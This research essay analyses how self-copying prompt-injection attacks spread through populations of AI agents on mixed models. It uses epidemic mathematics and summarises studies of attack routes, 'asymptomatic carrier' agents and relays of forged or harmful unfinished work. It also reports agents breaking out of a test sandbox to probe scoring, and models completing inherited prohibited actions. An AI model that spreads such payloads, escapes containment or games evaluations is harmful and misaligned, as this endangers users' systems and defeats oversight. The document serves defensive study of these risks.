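Resistance depended on the payload as well as the model. GPT-5.4 had been immune to the AI-supremacy ideology, but it was about as susceptible to the action payloads as Claude Haiku 4.5, the model the search had used to develop them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted both kinds completely. When Sonnet was the first carrier, it deleted the instructions from its own files and warned the other agent about them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its file of core instructions was blank. A firm that tested GPT-5.4 only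 on the ideology and then added it to a mixture as the resistant model would have missed its susceptibility to the action payloads.

The GPT-5.4 result also means that a self-spreading attack developed on Anthropic's model worked on OpenAI's. In a different experiment, a payload developed on Gemini 3 Flash compromised the next agent about 60% of the time on that model, about 5% on GPT-5.4 and never on Haiku. This pattern resembles the prompt-injection competition, where attacks that had beaten a resistant model transferred best, but the comparison is loose because the two payloads spread by different means.

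An attack can also keep spreading after its original message has faded. Some ideologies passed through ten agents, but each agent reworded and softened them. One began as a demand for AI rights and ended as a vaguer pledge to treat other minds as real. The action payloads survived better because they included instructions to copy them exactly. All four were still spreading after 20 hops, and by then some of the altered versions spread better than the originals. A test that only checks whether an attack is still spreading could therefore overstate the harm, and one that searches for the original wording could miss the attack altogether.

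### Five models, three routes

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-copying attack on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant software that *Share-Borne AI Virus* also used. It ran 2,250 trials, 50 for every combination of five models, three payloads and three routes. The routes were a web page, a skill package from a public marketplace, and a direct message from another agent. A trial counted as a success only if the attack stayed in the agent's settings, made the agent carry out the payload after a restart, and then made it pass the attack on during an ordinary task. The models came from MiniMax, DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM), Nvidia (Nemotron) and Moonshot AI (Kimi).

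| Model | Web page | Skill package | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |

When attacked through direct messages, the most vulnerable model was compromised about three times as often as the most resistant, so replacing some MiniMax agents with Kimi agents ought to slow an attack that spreads by conversation. When attacked through skill packages, four of the five models were compromised 87–91% of the time. Mixing models from those four developers would give almost no protection against attacks through skill packages, because the agents all trust the same marketplace and their models behave alike after installing a package from it.

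Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that success depended entirely on the route and not on the payload seems too strong. Overall success rates for the three payloads were fairly close, at 57% to 69%, but direct messages compromised GLM-5 in 62% of trials with one payload and 16% with another. On the routes where models differed, the payload could matter as much as the model, as it did for GPT-5.4.

Zhang and colleagues also broke the results down by stage. Kimi-K2.5 kept the attack in its settings in 65% of trials but carried out the payload in only 48%, because it often blocked the harmful command when it restarted. It passed the attack on in 55%, so in at least 7% of trials it spread the attack without carrying out the payload. They call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". Bob's assistant could refuse to send out the project's confidential files and still copy the request into its next report,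 where an assistant on C's model would read it. Neither a jailbreak test nor a transfer matrix would reveal the problem, since both would record a refusal.

Live conversation also gave the attack more chances than a document would, because each carrier could make up to three attempts of up to eight turns each. A single attempt compromised DeepSeek-V3.2 in 54% of trials and Kimi in 22%. Allowing three attempts raised these rates to 78% and 40%. The rate for GLM-5 rose by only eight percentage points, so models also differ in how well they resist repeated attempts.

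In a separate test of 90 chains of up to five hops, the attack spread an average of 4.8 hops through skill packages and 4.1 through web pages, which every agent receives in the same form. It averaged 3.0 hops through direct messages, which each agent had to write out again. These chains seem to have run on MiniMax-M2.5, the default and the most vulnerable of the five models, so they are closer to a worst case than a typical one.

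Zhang and colleagues also projected the attack onto 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They multiplied each model's success rate by five contacts per cycle, which gives 4.2 new compromises per carrier per cycle for MiniMax and 2.0 for Kimi. These figures are not reproduction numbers, because they cover only one cycle. If owners clean up 5% of compromised agents per cycle, as the projection assumes, the totals over a carrier's lifetime are between 21 and 32. *Share-Borne AI Virus* measured reproduction numbers between 1.3 and 2.1. Much of the difference presumably comes from the five contacts per cycle, which Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than observed. The projection also gives every agent in a population the same model.

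### Measuring hops between developers

The firebreak and weakest-model views disagree about what happens when a compromised agent writes to an agent running on another developer's model, and these results don't cover that case. *Share-Borne AI Virus* measured only monocultures, each with an attack tuned to its model. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared models one at a time. They expect an ideology to be harder to keep intact in a more varied pool of agents, but that is a guess. *AgentWorm* reports success rates for single models, not for pairs of sender and reader.

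Zha and Wang's *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) comes closer because it studies attacks that cross from one platform to another through shared messaging, according to the summary in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. But a platform is the software around an agent, and two platforms can run the same model, so an attack can cross platforms without reaching another developer's model.

The single-model figures give only a rough estimate of how often an attack would spread between different models. A DeepSeek assistant wrote the attack into 85% of its documents, and a Luna assistant accepted 69% of the copies it read, so a Luna assistant might be compromised by 59% of the documents it reads from a compromised DeepSeek assistant. The figure was 29% for documents from a compromised Luna assistant. If the estimate is right, adding DeepSeek assistants would double the risk to each Luna assistant that reads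 their work, as the weakest-model view predicts.

But the 69% is for an attack that took 4,002 test runs to fit to Luna. The DeepSeek assistant would pass on an attack fitted to DeepSeek, which might work on Luna rarely or never, just as the injections found on Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The true figure could be anywhere from near 0 to about 59%. If it is near 0, the DeepSeek assistants can't spread the attack to Luna, and the firebreak view is right for that attack. The single-model experiments can't narrow the range.

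An organisation could measure hops directly in an isolated copy of its own system. Testers would compromise an assistant on A's model with one of the attacks from the transfer tests, give it its normal writing tasks, and pass the resulting documents to clean assistants on each of the four models. They would repeat this for each of the other three models. The result would be a 16-cell grid like the transfer matrix, except that each cell would give the chance that a real document passes on the attack.

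For each document, the testers should record whether it carried the attack, whether the reader kept it, whether the reader acted on it, and whether the reader's own next document carried it. The last check finds carriers like Kimi-K2.5. Testing harmful and innocent-looking payloads separately would have revealed the difference in GPT-5.4. Files that people forward unchanged need a separate test because they skip the stage where most of the loss occurs.

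With 100 documents per cell, the figures would be about as precise as the transfer rates. Multiplying two cells to predict a chain from A through B to C is less reliable, because B's assistant may weaken or adapt the text that C's assistant reads. Testing a few complete chains of two or three hops would show how accurate such predictions are.

### Evidence from real networks

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of users at its peak, is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam reported in January 2026 that 506 posts containing prompt injections aimed at AI readers appeared there within 72 hours (cited in *Share-Borne AI Virus*). But this count doesn't show that any agent obeyed an injection.

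Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for signs of spread in about 1.4 million Moltbook posts made up to 18 March 2026. After removing one large spam campaign, they used keywords to select about 35,000 candidates, then a language model to narrow these to about 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, that seemed intended to propagate something. They searched the rest of the site for posts that repeated the same links, phrases or ideas.

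Several clusters looked like outbreaks at first. In the most prominent, posts urged agents to write in a particular forum and to repeat the invitation in all their later posts. Some agents did, but seven accounts posting at equal rates wrote the great majority of the messages. When those seven stopped, so did nearly everyone else, and there was no sign that the agents they had recruited went on to recruit others. Posts about Crustafarianism, a mock religion, were the only partial exception. They continued briefly after its main promoter slowed down, perhaps because humans had taken an interest too.

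They call this a rough analysis. The keywords targeted explicit language about spreading, so the search could have missed an attack that spread without an open request to repeat it. It could also have missed anything that agents passed on outside Moltbook. Still, the finding that no attack spread very successfully fits the rest of their evidence.

The failure of attacks on Moltbook is very weak evidence about whether mixing models slows their spread. Moltbook probably had a mixed population, since owners can run OpenClaw agents on models from many developers, but similar attacks also fail when they suit the model. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a copy of the network and tried to spread attacks through its posts, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Some posts compromised a first agent, but none reached a second, even though the attacks had been developed for those models. The agents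 gave posts less weight than direct messages, and the attack got mixed up with everything else they had read. Attacks spread moderately on Gemini only when an ordinary computer program did part of the copying.

According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that self-copying injections had emerged while it was training its own models against attacks. The injections spread through emails, files and Slack messages over several hops, but had no effect outside simulated tools. The report shows that such attacks can arise without anyone designing them to spread. Because it covers only one developer's models in simulation, it doesn't help settle whether using models from different developers slows or speeds the spread.

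The most serious incident of 2026 involved many agents acting together, without a jailbreak. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

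There may have been no hops from one agent to another in this case, so the 58% may not measure an attack's reach. The agents all came from one developer and were taking the same kind of test, so many of them could have arrived at the same idea separately. Others may have joined because of what they read on the board. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare agents that read the board before joining with agents that never read it. If the cause was a disposition that OpenAI's models share, agents from another developer might have stayed out. If it was persuasion, they might have joined as well, since the messages were in ordinary language that any model can read.

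## Calculating spread in a population of several models

The rate at which attacks spread between different developers' models is unknown and can't be calculated, but we can calculate how low it must be for a mixture of models to stop an attack. We can also identify populations where mixing models makes the spread worse whatever that rate is.

### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of agents that one compromised agent compromises while nearly all the others are still clean. If every agent runs the same model,

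R = *k* × *h*

where *k* is the fan-out and *h* is the chance that a reader falls to the attack and becomes able to pass it on. Suppose five agents read what Alice's assistant writes while it is compromised, and each has a 50% chance of falling. R is 2.5, so the first agent compromises about 2.5 others, those compromise about 6, and the next round adds about 16, until clean agents run short. If the chance were 15%, R would be 0.75 and each round would be smaller than the last.

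An attack with R below 1 dies out, but it still compromises some agents. Adding up the rounds gives an average total of 1/(1 − R) compromised agents, including the first. When R is 0.75, the average is four.

Fan-out is counted over the whole time an agent stays compromised, so owners can also lower R by cleaning agents sooner. If an assistant writes at a steady pace, halving the time it stays compromised halves R. However, R only counts jailbreaks that spread from one agent to another. If all forty assistants open the supplier's report, it may compromise several of them directly at once.

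### A table of senders and readers

When agents run on different models, the number of new compromises depends on which model writes a text and which model reads it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) adapts the next-generation matrix, a standard tool from epidemiology, to this problem. The paper studies unsafe behaviour that begins by accident in one agent and spreads when others take over its work, but the calculation is the same for a jailbreak.

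The matrix has a column for each sending model and a row for each receiving model. The entry for sender *a* and receiver *b* is the average number of agents on *b* that one compromised agent on *a* compromises:

K(*b*, *a*) = (contacts with agents on *b* while compromised) × (chance that an agent on *b* falls to what an agent on *a* passes on)

R for the whole population is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. After a few rounds, the mix of models among newly compromised agents settles into fixed proportions, and from then on each round compromises R times as many agents as the one before. With only one model, the matrix has a single entry, and R is again fan-out times success rate.

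Wu and colleagues stress that R has to be estimated for each deployment and can't be read from a benchmark. For example, in their own test of four model set-ups, agents took a harmful action in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of tasks where they inherited another agent's half-finished harmful work. At 40%, three readers per agent would push R above 1 if every agent that took a harmful action also passed the behaviour on. But the test measured neither the number of readers nor whether the behaviour was passed on.

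### Two groups that keep an attack going together

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a small example, with invented values, that shows why the whole matrix matters. One class of agents is networked and can write shared files and messages. The other is more isolated but reads some of what the first produces.

| | Networked agents it compromises | Isolated agents it compromises |
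|---|---|---|
| One compromised networked agent | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| One compromised isolated agent | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A compromised networked agent compromises an average of 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. A compromised isolated agent compromises 0.45 other isolated agents and 0.55 networked ones. Starting from one networked agent, the successive rounds contain 1.15, 1.26, 1.38 and 1.51 compromised agents, and the growth per round settles at R = 1.09. Checking each class separately would miss this growth, because both within-class rates are below 1.

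If *a* and *d* are the two within-class numbers, both below 1, and *b* and *c* are the two cross-class numbers, the attack grows exactly when

*b* × *c* > (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*)

Here 0.22 is greater than 0.1375. Halving either cross-class number would lower the left side to 0.11 and R to 0.96, so restricting traffic in one direction would be enough. Matsuoka's remedy cuts all four numbers and lowers R to 0.38.

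An R of 1.09 also means slow growth, since the number of new compromises doubles only about every eight rounds. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the median time between an assistant's compromise and each compromise it caused was 10 time steps, so doubling would take about 80 steps, longer than any run in the paper.

In this example, whether mixing two models that are each safe alone creates the danger depends on whether it gives agents more readers. It does if the two groups already existed and someone connected them, for instance if two departments with different developers' assistants began reading each other's documents. The comparison is different if an organisation replaces half of one population with another model and the number of readers stays the same. If the two classes were equally common models and agents read each other at random, half of a networked agent's readers would run its own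 model. Filling the population with that model would therefore double its R from 0.75 to 1.5, while the other model alone would have an R of 0.9. The mixture's R of 1.09 is between the two, so jailbreaks would spread less than with the first model alone but more than with the second.

### Several models that are equally easy to attack

The firebreak view is strongest when no model is better than the others. Suppose *n* models are equally common, agents read each other at random, and an attack has reproduction number R₁ in a population with only one of the models. Suppose also that the attack passes between agents on different models at a fraction *t* of the rate between agents on the same model.

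A compromised agent has 1/*n* of its readers on its own model, and it compromises R₁/*n* agents there. Each of the other *n* − 1 models also accounts for 1/*n* of its readers, and it compromises *t* × R₁/*n* agents on each. The total is the same whichever model the agent runs on, so it is the eigenvalue:

R = R₁ × (1 + (*n* − 1)*t*) / *n*

With R₁ at 2.5 and *t* at 0.1, R is 1.375 with two models, 1.0 with three and 0.81 with four. Three developers would leave the attack exactly at the threshold, and with four it would die out after reaching about five agents on average.

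| Models | *t* = 0.1 | *t* = 0.3 | *t* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 1.38 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

As the number of models grows, R falls toward a lower limit of *t* × R₁. With *t* at 0.5, that limit is 1.25, so adding models cannot stop the attack. A mixture of models can stop it only if *t* is below 1/R₁, which is 0.4 here. Even then, it can take an impractical number of models. At *t* = 0.3, for example, it would take eight.

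This is the formula for the effective number of independent models in another form, with *t* in place of the correlation. Four models with *t* at 0.1 count as 3.1 independent ones, and 2.5 divided by 3.1 is 0.81.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* found a reproduction number of 1.66 for assistants compromised early in a run, pooled across all four models it tested. With that value, two models would be enough to bring R below 1 if *t* were below about 0.2. If *t* were 0.5, it would take five models, and R would be only just under 1. An organisation therefore needs a fairly good estimate of *t* to know whether to buy from two developers or five.

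Unequal shares weaken the protection considerably. Suppose one of the four developers supplies 70% of the agents and the others 10% each. With *t* at 0.1, R is then 1.76, compared with 0.81 for equal shares, because most readers of the dominant model's documents also run that model. If an attack never crosses between models, R is R₁ times the largest share. In that case, the 50% maximum share that Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems would stop only attacks with an R₁ below 2.

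### Replacing a resistant model with a mixture

The opposite case assumes that one model really is harder to attack and that only the reader's weakness determines whether an attack succeeds. Each agent has five readers, and agents on the resistant model are jailbroken 15% of the time, whichever model wrote the document. If all agents run that model, R is 5 × 0.15, or 0.75, and attacks die out.

Now suppose the organisation moves half its agents to a model that falls 50% of the time. Of an agent's five readers, on average 2.5 fall at the lower rate and 2.5 at the higher one, so

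R = 2.5 × 0.15 + 2.5 × 0.50 = 1.625

The mixture has turned a population in which attacks die out into one in which they grow. R passes 1 once about one agent in seven (six of the forty assistants) runs on the weaker model.

If the organisation had started with only the weaker model, R would have been 2.5, and the same half-and-half mixture would have lowered it to 1.625. The formula from the firebreak case gives the same result. An attack that compromises one model 50% of the time and the other 15% has a *t* of 0.3, so with two models and R₁ at 2.5, R is 1.625. The mixture therefore slows the spread compared with a population of the weaker model, but speeds it compared with a population of the resistant one.

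In the second comparison, the mixture has a higher R than the resistant model alone, even if transfer is low. If the resistant agents never fell to the attack, the weaker half would still give an R of 5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25, compared with 0.75 for the resistant model. However, an attacker who prepared an attack for the resistant model might raise the 15% success rate against it.

In the firebreak case, no single model was a better choice than the others, because each was equally weak to attacks made for it. Real models are not equally weak, as the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the prompt-injection competition showed, so the choice of comparison matters a good deal in practice.

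*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* provides a rough check because its market simulation includes a mixture of three developers' models. The paper recorded how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash traded a stock in various situations, then simulated 400 agents that traded the same way. Without these agents, an external sell-off lowered the price by 9.2%. The fall was the same with Luna agents, but grew to 10.8% with Gemini agents and 17.3% with DeepSeek agents. With the three models mixed, it was 12.8%, close to their average. When a fake headline set off the selling, all three models tended to sell, and the market crashed in every run, whether the population was mixed or used a single model. The agents were reacting to prices and headlines and nobody had compromised them, so the simulation doesn't measure hops. Its results do fit the idea that a mixed population's result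 falls between those of its member models, and that mixing helps little when the models share a weakness.

### The chance that one agent starts an outbreak

Even when R is above 1, a chain can die out early by chance. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* calculates how often this happens using a branching process, a mathematical model in which each compromised agent independently compromises a random number of others. Its attack success rates come from published results of LivePI, a prompt-injection test in which 10.7% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant leading model.

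Let *k* be the fan-out, *p* the chance that a reader falls and passes the attack on, and *q* the chance that the whole chain eventually dies out. For the chain to die, each reader must either stay clean, with probability 1 − *p*, or fall and start a chain that itself dies out, with probability *p* × *q*. All *k* readers must end one way or the other, so

*q* = (1 − *p* + *pq*)^*k*

With a fan-out of 20 and *p* at 10.7%, R is 2.14 and the smallest solution for *q* is about 0.15, so one compromised agent has an 85% chance of starting an outbreak. With a fan-out of 10, R is 1.07 and the chance is 14%. In the same test, 29.6% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a fan-out of 4 is enough to put R above 1.

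The paper notes that these are upper estimates because an agent may follow an injection without passing it on. If agents on Opus 4.6 repeated an attack in only 42% of their documents, as GPT-5.6 Luna assistants did, R at a fan-out of 20 would fall from 2.14 to 0.90, too low for an outbreak.

The model also assumes that all agents spread the attack about equally well, which real agents don't. *Share-Borne AI Virus* gives a dispersion parameter of 0.79, where smaller values mean that a few agents do more of the spreading. Estimates for COVID-19 lie roughly between 0.1 and 0.6. With R at 1.66 and this dispersion, the usual formula gives one compromised agent a 36% chance of starting an outbreak. The chance would be 67% if the number of agents that each one compromised varied only by chance. An attack with the same R in two organisations can therefore be nearly twice as likely to take off in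 one of them.

Only the product of *k* and *p* affects R, so a more resistant model doesn't lower R if the fan-out rises in proportion. Suppose the forty assistants all read one shared channel. Each has 39 readers, so even with *p* at 10.7%, R is 4.2. Four equally resistant models with *t* at 0.1 would lower R to 1.36, which is still above the threshold, whereas the same four models brought an attack with an R₁ of 2.5 safely below the threshold.

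### Whether variation between models slows an attack

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* concludes from this model that monoculture "removes the variation in *p* that would otherwise slow spread". Twelve of the 15 trading systems it reviewed run on OpenAI's GPT-4 family, so an attack tuned to that family would have the same success rate at almost every hop.

The paper's formula doesn't support this as stated, because variation around the same average success rate changes neither the threshold nor the chance of an outbreak. If half of all agents are jailbroken 15% of the time and half 50% of the time, a randomly chosen reader is jailbroken 32.5% of the time. With five such readers, R is 1.625 and the chance of an outbreak is 76%, the same as if every agent were jailbroken 32.5% of the time. An attack tuned to GPT-4 would presumably do worse on other models, so mixing them in would slow it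 by lowering the average success rate, as in the firebreak case.

It does change the reach. The agents on the weaker model fall early, so later documents find mostly resistant readers. If agents read each other at random in a large population, the share *z* of a model's agents that eventually falls is

*z* = 1 − exp(−*k* × *p* × *Z*)

where *p* is that model's chance of falling and *Z* is the share of the whole population that falls. Solving this for both halves gives a reach of 53%, compared with 66% if every agent fell 32.5% of the time. About 74% of the weaker agents fall and 33% of the resistant ones.

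All of this assumes that a compromised agent spreads the attack equally well whatever model it runs on. If models differ in that too, a mixture can raise R. In general, when agents read each other at random,

R = (average *p*) × (average *k*) + Cov(*p*, *k*)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the agents that fall most easily also have the most readers. The table keeps the average chance of falling at 32.5% and the average fan-out at five, and changes only how they are distributed.

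| Population | R | Chance of an outbreak from a random agent | Reach if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent falls 32.5% of the time and has 5 readers | 1.63 | 76% | 66% |
| Half fall 50% of the time and half 15%, all with 5 readers | 1.63 | 76% | 53% |
| Same, but the weaker half has 8 readers and the resistant half 2 | 2.15 | 68% | 65% |
| Same, but the weaker half has 2 readers and the resistant half 8 | 1.10 | 20% | 18% |

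The last two populations contain the same models in the same numbers, but assigning the resistant model to the assistants with the most readers halves R and cuts the reach by almost three quarters. The third row has a higher R than the first two but a lower chance of an outbreak, because half the time the chain starts with a resistant agent that has only two readers.

Something similar happens when every agent has the same number of readers but one model copies the attack into more of its documents. Of the four models in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the two that accepted the attack most readily also repeated it most often. In an equal mixture of the four, R would be only about 5% higher than the value calculated from the averages alone, assuming each model kept its measured rates when it read another model's documents.

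Jędrzejewski and Mendes (2026), in *Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics*, found the same trade-off in a model of disease. Each individual had a fixed trait that made it both easier to infect and slower to recover. They compared populations with the same average trait but different amounts of variation. At a low transmission rate, infection was most common in the most varied population, but at twice that rate it was most common in the uniform one. They conclude that variation lowers the threshold but limits the final level of a very contagious disease. The lower threshold comes from combining the two disadvantages in one trait, so it shouldn't be taken as a general effect of diversity. An individual that stays infected for longer has more contacts in that time, much like an agent with more readers.

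*Coloured Epidemic Models* (2026), a mathematical study of epidemics in mixed populations, cites earlier work with a matching result. In that work, epidemics were larger in varied populations when the disease was less contagious, and larger in uniform populations when it was very contagious.

Jędrzejewski and Mendes also found that if individuals drew a new trait at every step, variation had no effect and only the average mattered. Assistant software that picked a model at random for each task would be close to this case, so it would behave differently from a population in which each assistant keeps its model.

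Individuals in their model can catch the disease again after recovering. Agents can also be compromised again, because cleaning them doesn't make them immune, so the share of agents compromised at any one time is a more useful measure than reach. In the projection by Zhang and colleagues, this share settles at 37% to 58%, depending on the model, even if owners clean half of the compromised agents in every cycle.

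An attack's reach also depends on what a jailbroken assistant passes on. In the firebreak formula, once Bob's assistant is jailbroken, it infects others on B's model at the full rate, as if it had reworded the attack to suit them. It might instead keep passing on text that suits A's model. With two models, R₁ = 2.5 and *t* = 0.1, R is 1.375 in both cases, but the attack reaches 49% of agents in the first and 30% in the second, where nearly all the jailbroken agents run on A's model. If every agent ran on A's model, the attack would reach 89%. Mixing models can therefore protect many agents even when it doesn't stop the attack.

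### Agents that mostly read their own developer's agents

Random reading is probably the least realistic assumption so far. People in the same department tend to get the same software, and they read each other's documents more than anyone else's. Agents that run on the same developer's model may therefore mostly read each other's output.

Let *c* be the share of an agent's readers that run on its own model. If the models are equally common and equally easy to attack, the firebreak formula becomes

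R = R₁ × (*c* + (1 − *c*)*t*)

With four developers and random reading, *c* is 0.25, and the earlier values (R₁ = 2.5 and *t* = 0.1) give an R of 0.81. If each developer's model served one department and 70% of reading took place within departments, R would be 1.83. The attack would start to grow once *c* passed one third, so ordinary working habits would remove the protection that four developers appear to give, and an organisation that counted only its developers would not notice.

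Clustering also raises R in the other case. Suppose again that half the agents fall 50% of the time and half 15%, with five readers each, but that 80% of each agent's readers run on the same model as that agent. R rises from 1.63 to 2.05 because the weaker agents now write mainly to one another. The overall reach hardly changes, at 53%, but the share of weaker agents that fall rises from 74% to 83%, while the share of resistant agents that fall drops from 33% to 23%.

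## Allowing for an attacker who starts with the weakest model

In the calculations so far, each model had a fixed chance of being compromised and attacks arrived at random. A real attacker can choose which model to attack and try again after a failure. In the prompt-injection competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once 22% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If an organisation ran Opus 4.5 on all but a few assistants, which ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, an attacker who found those few and made 50 attempts would almost certainly achieve a first breach.

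A supporter of the firebreak view can accept this and still argue that the attack stops at the Opus assistants. The best reply is that the attack may not need to get past them.

### Using an agent without compromising it

Once an attacker controls Alice's assistant, they can use it to send Bob's assistant ordinary messages that ask for a file, report a conclusion or hand over a half-finished job. These messages don't have to contain a jailbreak, so they could work even if Bob's model refuses every jailbreak that worked on Alice's. How far Bob's assistant trusts Alice's then matters much more than how often jailbreaks transfer between the two models.

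*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested this trust by having one agent ask another to run a malicious command. Every model complied, although the request contained no jailbreak. The paper infers that models apply different security rules to other agents than to people. The models tested dated from 2025 or earlier, and later ones seem more selective. Wang and Mannby gave models the same false report in two ways. The models accepted it in 102 of 120 trials when it came from an agent they had delegated the work to, but in 18 of 39 when it came as a message from a peer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected the peer's message every time but still accepted the delegated report. Bob's assistant is therefore safer if it treats the handover as a peer's message than if it delegates the reading to Alice's assistant.

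Protecting each agent separately may not be enough either, because, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write, "Individually safe agents can compose into unsafe systems." The CaMeL defence fixes an agent's plan from its user's request before the agent reads any outside material. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) connected three agents that all used CaMeL, one to coordinate, one to query a database and one to send notifications. A prompt injection left the first two agents' plans unchanged but altered the third's, presumably because the request it planned from already contained text from the database.

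Bob's assistant can do the attacker's work in this way without being compromised itself or compromising Carol's assistant, so neither the reproduction number nor reach goes up. But if five assistants act on whatever a compromised one asks of them, there may be up to five harmful actions for every assistant counted in reach. An attack with a reproduction number well below 1 could therefore still do a lot of damage. Jones and colleagues also showed in 2024 that combining two models can produce harmful work that neither would reliably produce alone, without compromising either.

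### A weak model reading for a strong one

The Claude Code and Codex experiments paired strong and weak models from one developer. Wang and Mannby also wrote a simple agent program that let them pair models from different developers. The task again used 180 short fictional passages, each with a question that had two possible answers. They counted an error only if the system answered correctly without the forgery and chose the attacker's answer with it. This time the forgery was several later documents that repeated one false claim. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 made no errors in 540 trials when they read the files themselves.

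| Lead model | Model that read the files | Forged answers in 180 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-OSS-20B | 148 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 118 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | 97 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5 nano | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 |

The first four pairs combine models from different developers and the fifth doesn't, but all five failed about half the time or more. With GPT-4o mini as the reader, it made almost no difference whether the lead was Opus or Sonnet. Weak readers therefore explain the errors better than mixing developers does. No pair combined two strong models from different developers, such as Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.5, the mixture a careful organisation would choose. Two of the weak readers are also several years old.

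Delegating reading to a weaker model adds risk only if the stronger model would have caught the forgery. Wang and Mannby's forgeries normally contained two clues: a date earlier than the record they claimed to correct, and a missing reference line. When they removed both clues from a forged correction, Opus 5 gave the forged answer in 175 of 180 trials when it read the correction itself and in 173 when it delegated the reading. Removing its weaker model would not protect an organisation against an attack like that.

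The paper concludes that a system is about as safe as its least safe member. Its figures support a looser version of this claim. Besides the Haiku comparison above, the weak reader in Claude Code, when run alone, gave the forged answer to 22 questions, and the combined system gave it to 20. In Codex the figures were 58 and 44. The combined systems were always much worse than the lead model and somewhat better than the reader. About 40% of their errors (57 of 139) came on questions that the reader had answered correctly alone. Testing the weakest model can therefore give a rough idea of how often a system will fail, but not on which tasks. Some of the mismatch between the reader's errors and the system's is chance, since repeated runs of the same question disagreed 13% of the time.

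In a further experiment, an attacker misled a worker agent, which then reported its conclusion to a third agent that saw neither the attacker nor the original passage. Wang and Mannby tried five models as the third agent: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the worker had accepted the false answer, the third agent repeated it in 751 of 757 trials. It made no errors in 780 trials with an honest worker. In this experiment, using a stronger model than Gemini 2.5 Flash as the third agent gave no added protection.

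This seems less alarming given that the third agent had only a colleague's report and nothing to compare it with. A careful person would probably have believed it too. When Wang and Mannby also supplied the original passage, errors fell to zero, even though the workers were still reporting the false answer. In Claude Code, asking the reader to quote the original record cut errors from 15 in 40 trials to 3, and telling it that the files might be unreliable cut them to 1. The lead model took about half as many steps when it delegated, so Wang and Mannby suspect that delegation removes the occasion to check, but they haven't tested this directly. A jailbreak also differs from a false fact because the final agent can sometimes recognise a harmful request from its content alone.

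### Handing over unfinished work

An agent that takes over a job from another may finish it without checking whether it should have been started. Wu and colleagues tested this with *RogueHandoff-20*, a set of 20 simulated office tasks such as releasing software, paying refunds and preserving legal records. In each, the agent could inspect the situation, take a prohibited action or complete the task safely. First, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with weakened refusals inspected the situation and carried out the harmful version of each task in an isolated simulation. The researchers then deleted the result of the prohibited action and everything after it, so the action appeared to be prepared but not yet run. They gave this unfinished session to another model and told it to continue. For comparison, they also gave each model an ordinary task and, separately, the harmful request. They scored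 the models using a log of completed actions, so only talking about causing harm didn't count.

| Model | Ordinary task | Harmful request made directly | Unfinished harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

In the top row, Qwen continues work that Qwen began, so only the other three rows measure a handover between different models. In those three, inheriting the work raised the rate of harm by 30 to 45 percentage points. When the unfinished action was written out as text, a service that a third party labelled GPT-5.5 showed a similar rise, from 21% to 53%.

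These figures give an estimate of how much a relay helps an attacker. GLM-5.3 carries out the harmful request 20% of the time when the attacker makes it directly. If the attacker instead gives the request to a Qwen agent, which starts on it 90% of the time, and a GLM-5.3 agent then takes over and continues 55% of the time, the harm occurs in about 50% of cases (0.90 × 0.55). The same route raises the figure for GLM-5.3 Flash from 10% to 36%. In a population running only Qwen, the figure would be 90%, so each mixture falls between its two members, as in the earlier calculation with a weaker model added.

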